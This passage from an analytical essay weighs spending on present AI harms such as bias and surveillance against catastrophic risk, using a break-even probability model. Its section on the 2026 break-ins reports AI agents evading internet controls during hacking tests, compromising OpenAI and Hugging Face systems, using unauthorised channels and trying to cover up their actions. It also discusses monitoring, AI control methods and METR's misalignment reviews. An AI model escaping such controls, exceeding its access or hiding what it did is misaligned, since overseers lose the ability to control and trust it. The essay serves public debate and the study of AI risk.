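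The evidence about politicians is the most out of date, because three states have since passed laws on catastrophic risk. But Colorado's new law on automated decisions shows that state legislatures have not abandoned present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of existential risk might cause some distraction from these harms, but conclude that the claim that it does is "largely unsupported". That is fair, though the claim may lack support because nobody has measured the right thing.

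They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings of 2023, both in Google searches and in funding. The grants are the most informative evidence. The Ford Foundation's annual support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 under a 2021 grant ($1 million over three years) to $550,000 under an August 2023 grant ($1.1 million over two). Its annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, nearly quadrupled between the same two years, from about $114,000 to $443,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms.

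However, interest in all AI issues was growing at the time. Suppose foundations spent $100 million on AI's dangers one year, half of it on present harms, and $300 million the next, a third of it on present harms. Spending on present harms would have doubled, from $50 million to $100 million, but it would have reached $150 million if its share had stayed the same. A critic could say that work on catastrophic risks had taken $50 million from work on present harms. A defender could reply that donors gave the extra money only because they feared a catastrophe, and would otherwise have spent it on malaria.

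Settling this would require knowing what donors would otherwise have funded and where staff would otherwise have worked. When a researcher starts studying how AI might escape control, work on present harms loses someone if she left a team that works on bias, but not if she would otherwise have worked in advertising. Neither Hoes and Gilardi's ratings nor the search trends track such movements, and a list of grants shows only where the money went.

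### Institutions and resilience

In November 2026 a group with a different starting point founded STABL, a non-profit research organisation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort views of AI by whether they take two things seriously: AI's power to transform society, and the *bottlenecks* that limit its effects, such as regulation and the slow pace at which organisations change. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's strongest critics share this outlook, because they rely mainly on slowing AI down. Other people understand the bottlenecks well but use them to protect existing jobs and institutions from change.

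Few people have explored the "missing quadrant", which takes both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make testing faster, whereas an enthusiast might ignore the trials and a defender of the status quo might only point them out. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they said that calling a technology normal did not understate its impact.

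Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. If so, criminals will be able to use other models even if the leading companies make their own behave well. Society will therefore also need *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defence today.

Resilience can reduce both kinds of harm. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from a criminal with an AI agent this year and from a much larger attack later. Some defences against catastrophe have also cost very little. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the UN's Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant.

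Someone who fears superintelligence could answer that it might attack every defence at once, and that nobody recovers from extinction. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI's effects will outpace institutions so completely. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. They sensibly plan to repeat such tests as models improve, since the gap could close. Resilience measures also compete for money, because a vaccine factory and an appeals office for tenants rejected by a screening program protect against different harms.

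### Where the trade-off is real

A parliament short of time can address both kinds of harm in one AI bill, but opponents of either half may then defeat the whole bill. Urgent problems can also draw attention away from distant ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when some writers warned that governments were losing sight of climate change and nuclear proliferation.

Governments sometimes set aside both kinds of harm in favor of another priority. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, citing American leadership in AI.

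In some fields, qualified researchers are scarcer than money, because few people can test the most advanced models and companies pay them very well. A public body that employs such people has to decide which dangers they should study, and Britain's made that decision publicly.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government held a two-day international summit on AI safety in November 2023. According to its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the summit would focus on misuse of the most advanced AI and on loss of control, and leave bias and job losses mainly to other forums. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise those other risks, and Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit to a climate summit that discusses global warming instead of local air pollution.

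The AI Safety Institute, which the UK government launched at the summit, had a broader remit. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said it would test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as well as AI's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

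The institute did some of this work. In one test, described three months later (AI Safety Institute, 2024), researchers asked a language model to recommend careers for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. In the second case it usually suggested becoming a historian. The institute had about two dozen researchers and could not test every new model, but it said it was expanding its work on AI's effects on society.

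On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse.

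In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned". He pointed to scandals over biased systems in several countries, including the Netherlands, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with such risks. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was already dealing with bias. He cited its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination, and its work on checking that organisations use AI responsibly.

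The same day, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told parliament that the new name reflected the priorities on which the team had "always focussed". That is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which named bias as a priority, or with the institute's own test of career advice. Kyle made a better argument in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not deciding what counts as discrimination. Judgements about fairness do involve political values, but researchers can measure how often a model gives richer and poorer teenagers different advice and let politicians decide whether that is acceptable.

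Fear of catastrophe does not seem to be the main reason the institute stopped working on bias. Its remit had included both bias and loss of control for more than a year. The government justified the change on grounds of national security, crime and economic growth, and on the same day it announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow. Two of the dangers it moved up the list, fraud and child sexual abuse, are present harms with many victims. Relations with Washington may also have played a part, since Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, but the government did not give that as a reason.

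Catastrophic risk was still relevant. Biological weapons could cause a catastrophe, and Kyle also warned in his letter that danger might come "from the models themselves". The government kept these subjects and dropped bias because it ranked risks by how serious they were, as people who put catastrophe first usually do. Some work on society also survived. In May 2025 the trade association techUK (2025) reported that the institute was still investigating whether AI could disrupt society or manipulate people's opinions. Kyle did not say in his letter how many people had worked on bias or what they did next, so we can't tell from it how much research Britain lost.

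The institute's staff are still its scarcest resource. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the institute to help build a British industry that tests AI systems, but warn it against overstretching its technical staff. The institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access after 17 days.

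The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported the same month that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI in Britain, so some people harmed by AI cannot get redress. It wants a new regulator to protect their rights. That would allow the institute to keep its researchers on security while the regulator dealt with bias, but ministers would have to fund both bodies and find time in parliament for the bill.

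## Which of the arguments hold as AI becomes more capable

Even if British ministers funded both bodies, they would still have to decide which should get the next million pounds. Their decision may depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and many people now take that possibility more seriously than they did. Simple algebra shows how likely a catastrophe must be to change the decision, and which of the five arguments for putting present harms first would still hold if the decision changed.

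### The break-even probability

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend, and spending it on present AI harms would prevent harm as bad as *B* deaths. Most of these harms don't kill anyone, so a year of wrongful imprisonment, for example, has to count as some fraction of a death. The government may also give the victims extra weight *w*, perhaps because they are very poor. The value of the spending is then *wB*.

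If the government works on catastrophic risk instead, it removes a fraction *f* of that risk. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the number of people it would kill. The probability falls by *fp*, which saves *fpL* lives on average. Present harms should therefore come first if

*wB* > *fpL*

The two sides are equal when *p* = *wB*/(*fL*), the *break-even probability*. If the chance of a catastrophe is higher than this, the money does more good when spent against it.

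Suppose *B* is 1,000, *w* is 10, *f* is 1/10,000 and *L* is 8 billion. Work on present harms is then worth 10,000 lives. If a catastrophe were otherwise certain, work to prevent it would save 800,000 lives on average, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is 10,000/800,000, or 1.25%. A government should therefore spend the money on present harms if it puts the risk at 1%, but on preventing catastrophe if it puts the risk at 2%.

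If *f* is 1/1,000,000, the money would save 8,000 lives on average even if the catastrophe were certain. The formula gives a break-even probability of 125%, which is impossible, so no estimate of the risk would reverse the priority.

| Fraction of the risk removed (*f*) | *w* = 1 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 1/100,000 | 1.25% | 12.5% | Present harms always first |
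| 1/1,000,000 | 12.5% | Present harms always first | Present harms always first |

These inputs are illustrative, but they show how two arguments can support each other. With no extra weight and *f* at 1/10,000, the break-even probability is 0.125%. A tenfold weight alone raises it to only 1.25%, and making *f* a hundred times smaller alone raises it to only 12.5%. Together they raise it to 125%, which is more than any probability can be. So someone who gives priority to the poor and also thinks that catastrophe research achieves very little can ignore disputes about *p*, though neither belief would be enough alone.

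The break-even probability doesn't depend on the size of the budget if *B* and *f* both shrink in proportion to it. A donor with a thousandth of the government's money would either prevent harm equal to one death or remove one ten-millionth of the risk, so her break-even probability would still be 1.25%.

Realistic values of *f* are very hard to find. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assumed that spending $400 billion would cut a 17% risk of global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If every dollar reduced the risk equally, $1 billion would remove about 1/68,000 of it, which lies between the two values used above. But most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, so we can infer little about AI from this estimate.

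### What the model leaves out

The model ranks only the uses of the next sum of money. Once the government has repaired the worst software, spending the same amount again might prevent harm equal to 100 deaths instead of 1,000, and the break-even probability would fall from 1.25% to 0.125%. A government with a large budget might therefore start with present harms and then move on to preventing catastrophe.

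The model also keeps *f* fixed when *p* changes, which may be wrong. If researchers raise their estimate of *p* from 1% to 10% because they discover that their safety methods don't work, the same discovery might make *f* ten times smaller. This would cancel out the increase in *p*, and present harms would keep their priority. If *p* rises because advanced AI is arriving sooner, *f* might rise too, since researchers would have more capable systems to study.

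Giving extra weight to poor people on only one side of the comparison would be unfair. If the poorest tenth of humanity gets a weight of 10 and everyone else gets 1, the average victim of extinction has a weight of 1.9 (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1). Work on preventing catastrophe is then worth nearly twice as much, and the break-even probability falls from 1.25% to about 0.66%.

Remedies that help with both problems instead raise the break-even probability. If money spent on present harms also removed a fraction *g* of the catastrophic risk, the break-even probability would be *wB*/((*f* − *g*)*L*). If *g* is half of *f*, it doubles to 2.5%, and if *g* is as large as *f*, present harms always come first.

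The model counts only the deaths of people alive today. A longtermist who counted 80 billion lives would get 0.125%. The model also leaves out a permanent loss of control in which nobody died. Nor does it include deadlines, which can be a reason to do research first even when repairs would save more lives.

### What happens to each argument when the risk rises

| Argument | Place in the model | If *p* rises | Cost of keeping it |
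|---|---|---|---|
| Justice: priority to the worst off | Weight *w* | Loses once *p* passes the break-even probability | Ever larger weights |
| Justice: duty to repair | Constraint on wrongdoers | Holds | Few people have the duty, and it may stop them preventing a disaster |
| Certainty of harm | Discount on catastrophe | Weakens, often twice over | Discounting even good evidence |
| Identifiable victims, under ex ante contractualism | Ban on adding up small risks | Holds | Also ranks many present harms below catastrophe |
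| Tractability | Fraction *f* | Holds only if *f* is very small | Giving way when someone finds a promising project |
| Democratic legitimacy | Rule about who decides | Holds | The public may choose catastrophe |

Priority to the worst off gives present harms a finite extra weight. At a risk of 10%, with *f* at 1/10,000, that weight would have to be more than 80 for present harms to come first. This is over three times the weight of 25 that a logarithmic curve gave someone at welfare 4 relative to someone at welfare 100. A prioritarian can choose a steeper curve, but if she does so only because *p* has gone up, she is adjusting her values to protect a conclusion. The argument that injustice grows with delay relies on *B* instead. If a year's delay makes a harm 7% worse, acting now prevents more of it, but a large enough rise in *p* can outweigh this too.

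Under the duty to repair, the Dutch state owes its victims the same compensation whether *p* is 1% or 50%, because a debtor can't withhold what he owes in order to do more good elsewhere. But if the duty had no exceptions, the state would have to pay even when the same money was the only way to prevent a certain catastrophe, and hardly anyone would accept that. Suppose instead that the duty gives way when more than 10,000 lives are at stake for every death's worth of harm that the state owes, which is equivalent to setting *w* at 10,000. With *f* at 1/10,000, no probability would be high enough to override the duty. But if the same money could secure a treaty that removed 1% of the risk, the treaty should come first whenever *p* was above 12.5%.

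The argument from certainty is that speculative deaths should count for less. Counting them at a tenth of their usual value, for example, would raise the break-even probability from 1.25% to 12.5%. But evidence that raises *p* often makes the danger less speculative too. If *p* rose from 1% to 10% and the discount disappeared, work on catastrophe would become a hundred times as valuable. Better evidence of danger therefore weakens this argument faster than it weakens the others. Anyone making the argument also has to avoid counting their doubts twice. If they have already lowered their estimate from 10% to 2% because the case for catastrophe is weak, they need a separate reason, such as ambiguity aversion, to apply the discount as well.

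Caring more about identifiable victims only adds another finite weight. Ex ante contractualism, however, can favour one doomed person over 80 million expected lives, because it never adds up the small complaints of 8 billion people. Each person's complaint about catastrophe is *fp*, which can't exceed *f* even if the catastrophe is certain. The argument therefore holds however high *p* rises, but few people will accept its conclusion.

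The tractability argument can hold when *p* is high without any unusual moral theory, but only while *f* stays very small. Anyone who relies on it has to keep checking whether *f* has risen.

The argument from democratic legitimacy concerns who should choose the values, and it does not change any quantity in the formula. A company gains no right to choose those values for everyone just because the danger is grave. But the public may not choose what critics of the industry expect. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in mid-September, soon after the Anthropic researchers' warnings. Franzen cites another poll from that month, by Blue Rose Research, in which 64% thought advanced AI was likely to endanger human survival someday, and 80% expected heavy job losses in the next five to ten years. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic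 Party, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI. Even so, anyone who says the public should decide has to accept its decision if it puts preventing catastrophe first.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They communicated through channels they had no permission to use. Futrelle reports that about 1,200 agents took part and tried to cover up what they had done.

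Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search of its own records covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious. The company judged that its models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide anything.

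People drew very different conclusions from the summer's incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face case, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Futrelle. She was describing how far the agents had got, not the probability of a takeover. She also feared that future groups of agents would hide better, so the world might not get such a clear warning again.

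Many security specialists instead blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek a middle position. They agree that OpenAI did not adequately protect its systems. They think the Hugging Face incident would have been prevented by known methods of *AI control*, which limit what an agent can do even if its goals are wrong. But they expect control to fail against more capable agents unless companies invest in better methods. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

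An incident should raise someone's estimate of *p* only if it was more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose she starts at 1% and thinks the break-ins were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. Her odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, so her estimate rises to about 2.9%, which is above the break-even probability of 1.25%. If she thinks careless companies would have had such incidents in either world, her estimate should stay at 1%.

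Kapoor and Narayanan's view also affects *f*. They believe extra money for AI control would probably achieve more than extra money for alignment (giving AI the right goals). If known methods would have stopped the most famous incident of the year and companies didn't use them, some work on loss of control is quite tractable. Even a critic who accepts everything they say about careless companies has to give up part of the argument from tractability.

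Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Cotra most about what happens next. They point out that these agents were bad at hiding, and that everyone learned of the problem while it was still far from causing serious harm. Society then reacted strongly. If that pattern continues, people will have time to respond as *p* rises. But if later agents hide better, as Cotra fears, people may see fewer incidents while the danger grows.

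### Researchers' estimates

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects public estimates of *p(doom)*, the insiders' term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%. AMI Labs founder Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

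With *w* at 10 and *f* at 1/10,000, all of these estimates except perhaps LeCun's would justify putting catastrophe first. With *f* at 1/1,000,000, even Yampolskiy's would justify spending the next sum on present harms. So two people with very different estimates of the danger can still agree about the budget, while two who share an estimate can disagree because only one of them thinks safety research works.

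The estimates are also not fully comparable. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that leaves people alive, so *L* is not always 8 billion. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade, but many estimates have no date. Scribner also cites a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. The experts presumably did not expect false information to kill everyone, so it would be a mistake to use these figures in the formula with *L* at 8 billion.

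Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific though it has no data behind it. That is true, but 0.1% has no better data behind it, and a government that spends nothing on the risk is acting as if it knew the figure was low. The model makes this problem a little easier, because the government only has to decide whether *p* is above or below the break-even probability. If the break-even probability is 1.25%, the government could conclude that the risk is well above it without choosing between 5% and 20%. If it is 12.5%, the government would have to make that choice, which nobody can do with much confidence.

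Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why better figures are hard to get. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to say confidently how large the risk could be, even over a few months.

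Researchers have also expressed alarm without giving estimates. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had worried about AI for many years, so he is a poor example of a sceptic changing his mind. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced AI. That counts against Richards and colleagues' suggestion that most researchers saw extinction as a distant prospect, although people can also want a slowdown because of jobs or fraud.

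### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training.

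The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusions changed. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

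Anyone who puts present harms first because this independent review found the risk low is relying on doubts about what AI can do. If models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much damage, they become less safe as they improve, unless safeguards or alignment improve too. A finding that the models reliably pursued the right goals would have offered some reassurance about their more capable successors.

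In November, after Anthropic had given it much more access to private data, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities that matter for such research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If METR's confidence depends on models being weak, it will need good measurements to know when they no longer are.

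In *Will AI Harm Us?*, the philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) argues that AI agents have impressive abilities but are still too unreliable to take control from people. He says this protects people only "for now", since companies are working hard to make agents reliable. Both he and METR may be right that the risk is low today, but a programme started now that takes five years to produce results will have to deal with the models of 2031.

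More capable AI does not have to be more dangerous. Franzen argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people could use other powerful AIs to fight back. His first argument holds only if intelligence brings good values, which is doubtful, since clever people can be cruel. His second is stronger, but it depends on those other AIs siding with humans. Thorstad's doubts about whether AI would seek power are a better reason to think that *p* might stay low as AI improves, because they do not rely on intelligence making an agent kind.

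### Harms from AI that fails and AI that works

Present harms also change as AI becomes more capable. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, argues that critics and regulators too often assume AI systems work and ask only whether it is ethical to use them. Many systems fail at the tasks people bought them to do. If failure causes most of the harm, better AI might remove much of it without help from campaigners, and *B* would fall.

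Self-driving cars are an encouraging example. Buolamwini mentioned cars that failed to track pedestrians, but Skorburg reports that by June 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had covered over 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The remaining crashes still hurt people, and their number will grow as Waymo adds cars. If crashes per mile halve while the cars drive four times as far, AI will be involved in twice as many crashes, even though the roads may be safer overall.

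Raji and her co-authors' account also helps show which failures progress might not fix. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes when it reads a medical scan. But no model can tell whether someone is a criminal from a photograph of their face, because a face does not contain that information. Other systems fail because a company exaggerated what they could do, and companies can exaggerate the abilities of better models too.

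Better AI can even make the remaining errors more dangerous, because people stop checking for them. Suppose analysts use a chatbot to write 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a serious error, and they catch all but five. With a better chatbot, only ten reports contain a serious error, but the analysts now trust it and miss eight of them, so more errors get through than before.

Something similar may have happened in the American military. In Jacobin, Marcetic recounts a CNN story that an analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had already taken off to help intercept the ship when officials discovered the mistake. CNN partly blamed younger analysts' trust in the technology. Marcetic points out that a war between the United States and China could turn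 nuclear, so this mistake might have led to a catastrophe without any superintelligence.

He argues that AI does harm now because it is flawed, not because it is smarter than people. That fits his example of the Chinese ship well, but it doesn't fit all his examples. He also describes students who learn less because they let chatbots write their essays, and cites a figure that 95% of students now use AI for assignments. Students hand in these essays because they are passable. If chatbots wrote worse ones, fewer students would hand them in, so further progress is likely to make the problem worse.

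Surveillance is another harm that may grow when AI works well. Suppose a city's cameras scan a million faces a day for wanted people, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in every thousand. The police would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, too many to follow up. If the error rate fell to one in 100,000, they would get about ten, and watching the whole city would become practical. Fewer people would go to jail over a mistaken match, but a government could track every protester. *Gender Shades* revealed a failure that companies could correct by making their software more accurate for darker-skinned women, but that would also make those women easier to track.

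Cyberattacks may grow for the same reason. The American defence think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in March that AI had not been smart enough to run cyber campaigns on its own, and that trust would replace ability as the main limit on its military use. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan considered AI-driven hacking an urgent risk, though they were not certain that AI would favour attackers over defenders. According to Franzen, Amodei suggested that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Skorburg worries about a slower change, in which companies make AI reliable by rebuilding people's work around it.

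If these harms grow quickly enough, the case for putting present harms first could still hold after *p* rises, even if nobody's values change. Suppose a budget can now prevent harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths, with 800 from AI that fails and 200 from AI that works. Two years later, the first figure has halved to 400 and the second has risen to 3,600, so *B* is 4,000 and the break-even probability has risen from 1.25% to 5%. Present harms would still come first if *p* had risen from 1% to 4% over those two years, but not if it had risen to 10%.

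However, *B* includes only the harm that the money can prevent. A tenfold increase in surveillance would raise *B* only if someone could stop some of it, which may be difficult when the government that controls the budget is also doing the surveillance. Spending on defending hospitals and water companies against hackers looks more promising, and it might also reduce the catastrophic risk.

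## Whether these arguments were the real reasons all along

An argument for putting present harms first can still hold after great progress in AI, even if it was never anyone's main reason. Some people suspect that critics of the AI industry mostly ignored catastrophe because they doubted AI could cause one, and that they turned to arguments about justice and democracy when that doubt became hard to defend.

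In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans gave this suspicion some support in *Transformer*. He argued that the political left had mostly accepted the idea that a language model only strings likely words together, and that it took this to settle what AI can do "now and in the future". He found the idea in similar words in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1*. Someone who believes it can dismiss warnings of an AI takeover without a theory of justice.

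### A test for a person's reasons

A simple test is to ask whether someone would still have put present harms first if she had thought AI could do what a catastrophe would require, such as making plans that last for months and deceiving the people in charge. Finding a chatbot useful every day is not enough, because she could still doubt that AI could ever do those things.

Doubt about what AI can do can be a person's *sole* reason for putting present harms first. It can be one of several *joint* reasons that are enough only together. Or it can be *redundant*, because another of her reasons would be enough without it.

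Suppose three donors all say that AI is too weak to kill everyone and that it is hurting poor people now. They agree about how much harm their money could prevent. With no extra weight for present victims, the break-even probability of catastrophe would be 0.125% for each of them. But they give those victims different weights and disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

| Donor | Weight given to present victims | Her estimate of the risk | Her break-even probability | If she raised her estimate to 5% | If she dropped the extra weight |
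|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 (no extra weight) | 0.1% | 0.125% | Catastrophe first | No change |
| Beth | 10 | 0.5% | 1.25% | Catastrophe first | Catastrophe first |
| Clara | 100 | 0.1% | 12.5% | Present harms first | Present harms first |

Ana's only reason is her doubt about AI, whatever she says about the poor. Clara has doubts too, but the weight she gives to present victims would be enough without them. Beth needs both reasons. She fails the test because she would change her mind if she came to think AI dangerous, but her concern for the poor is real. Without it, she would already be giving her money to prevent a catastrophe.

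Nobody can infer such numbers from a person's published work, because an essay shows which premises its conclusion needs but not what the writer would do if one of them turned out to be false. Looking at people who have come to accept that AI is capable helps, but any of them who then decided to put catastrophe first would no longer be arguing for prioritizing present harms. The critics who still argue for it in 2026 are therefore not a fair sample of those who did in 2021.

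### The harms in the "stochastic parrots" paper

The suspicion is strongest about *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of doubters' favourite phrase. The paper uses the phrase for a system that stitches pieces of language together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". This definition appears only in the sixth of eight sections, after several pages on other problems.

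"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed environmental harm first. It cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person was responsible for about five tonnes a year. It asked whether people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should fairly have to bear the environmental harm from English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

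They then discussed the text that models learn from. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. The makers of another data set removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most related to sex, a filter that would also have removed pages written by and for LGBTQ people.

Neither complaint depends on whether a model understands language, and the same is true of privacy. A determined user can get a model to reproduce personal information from its training data, and larger models are more susceptible to this. Bender and colleagues themselves point out that this risk "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence".

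The complaint about wasted research in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does depend on the claim that language models don't understand language. The paper says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when a model does well on tests of understanding, and that researchers who chased high scores were neglecting better approaches. If training larger models was a good route to understanding, those researchers spent their time well.

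Some of the other harms come from AI's mistakes. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them", an error a better translator would not have made. Others grow as AI improves. Extremists who want to fill a message board with imaginary supporters need fluent text, and a better model writes it more convincingly.

Most of the harms on the list would worry even someone who thought that language models understood every word. Bender and colleagues published it more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, so it is hard to argue that they thought of these harms only after AI had surprised them. But they were arguing against ever larger language models, not against work on catastrophe, so nobody can tell from the paper whether they would have put the same harms ahead of a 5% chance of extinction.

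Their claim about meaning also differs from capability scepticism. They accepted that a model might do very well on tests designed to require understanding, and denied only that this showed understanding. A program could break into a hospital's network without meaning anything by the commands it wrote. Eryk Salvaggio, a writer and artist who has often defended the paper, says in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that the metaphor "was not an indictment of what the system could do". In a later close reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) takes a stochastic parrot to be a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, though he concedes that this may not be quite what the paper claimed.

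Most people came across the phrase "stochastic parrots" without reading the paper. According to the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, many of the paper's points about danger were defensible, but it was the claim in the title that spread. People who picked up only that claim learned to doubt what AI can do, but not the paper's arguments about the Maldives or privacy. In March 2023, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors encouraged the popular reading by dismissing powerful digital minds as "imagined".

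### An argument with "if" in it

Two months later Lazar and colleagues argued that present risks were more urgent than extinction. They wrote that most signatories of the statement on extinction probably believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would take a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. "If this is so", they continued, more urgent risks should get more weight.

This is a fair way to argue, because it holds opponents to their own beliefs, but it makes the urgency of present harms depend partly on a forecast. Lazar and colleagues also wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. By this reasoning, a much higher estimate of the danger would lead to a shutdown rather than more audits of hiring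 software.

By the autumn of 2026 some well-known researchers feared a catastrophe very soon, so the essay's "if" no longer holds for them. This doesn't affect other parts of the essay. Lazar and colleagues thought that people would misuse AI long before any system went rogue, and that the rules the industry proposed would entrench its leaders' power. They also asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for building godlike AI. None of these arguments requires AI to be weak, but we can't tell from the text whether they would have been enough without the forecast.

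Narayanan's later views are more informative. He and Kapoor now admit that they underestimated AI's progress at hacking, and he has come to favour more money for AI control, but he still puts institutions and resilience first. So his general outlook did not depend on expecting AI to improve slowly. However, he still expects bottlenecks to limit AI's effects, so he has not yet had to say what he would put first without them.

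### *The AI Con* and the critics of 2026

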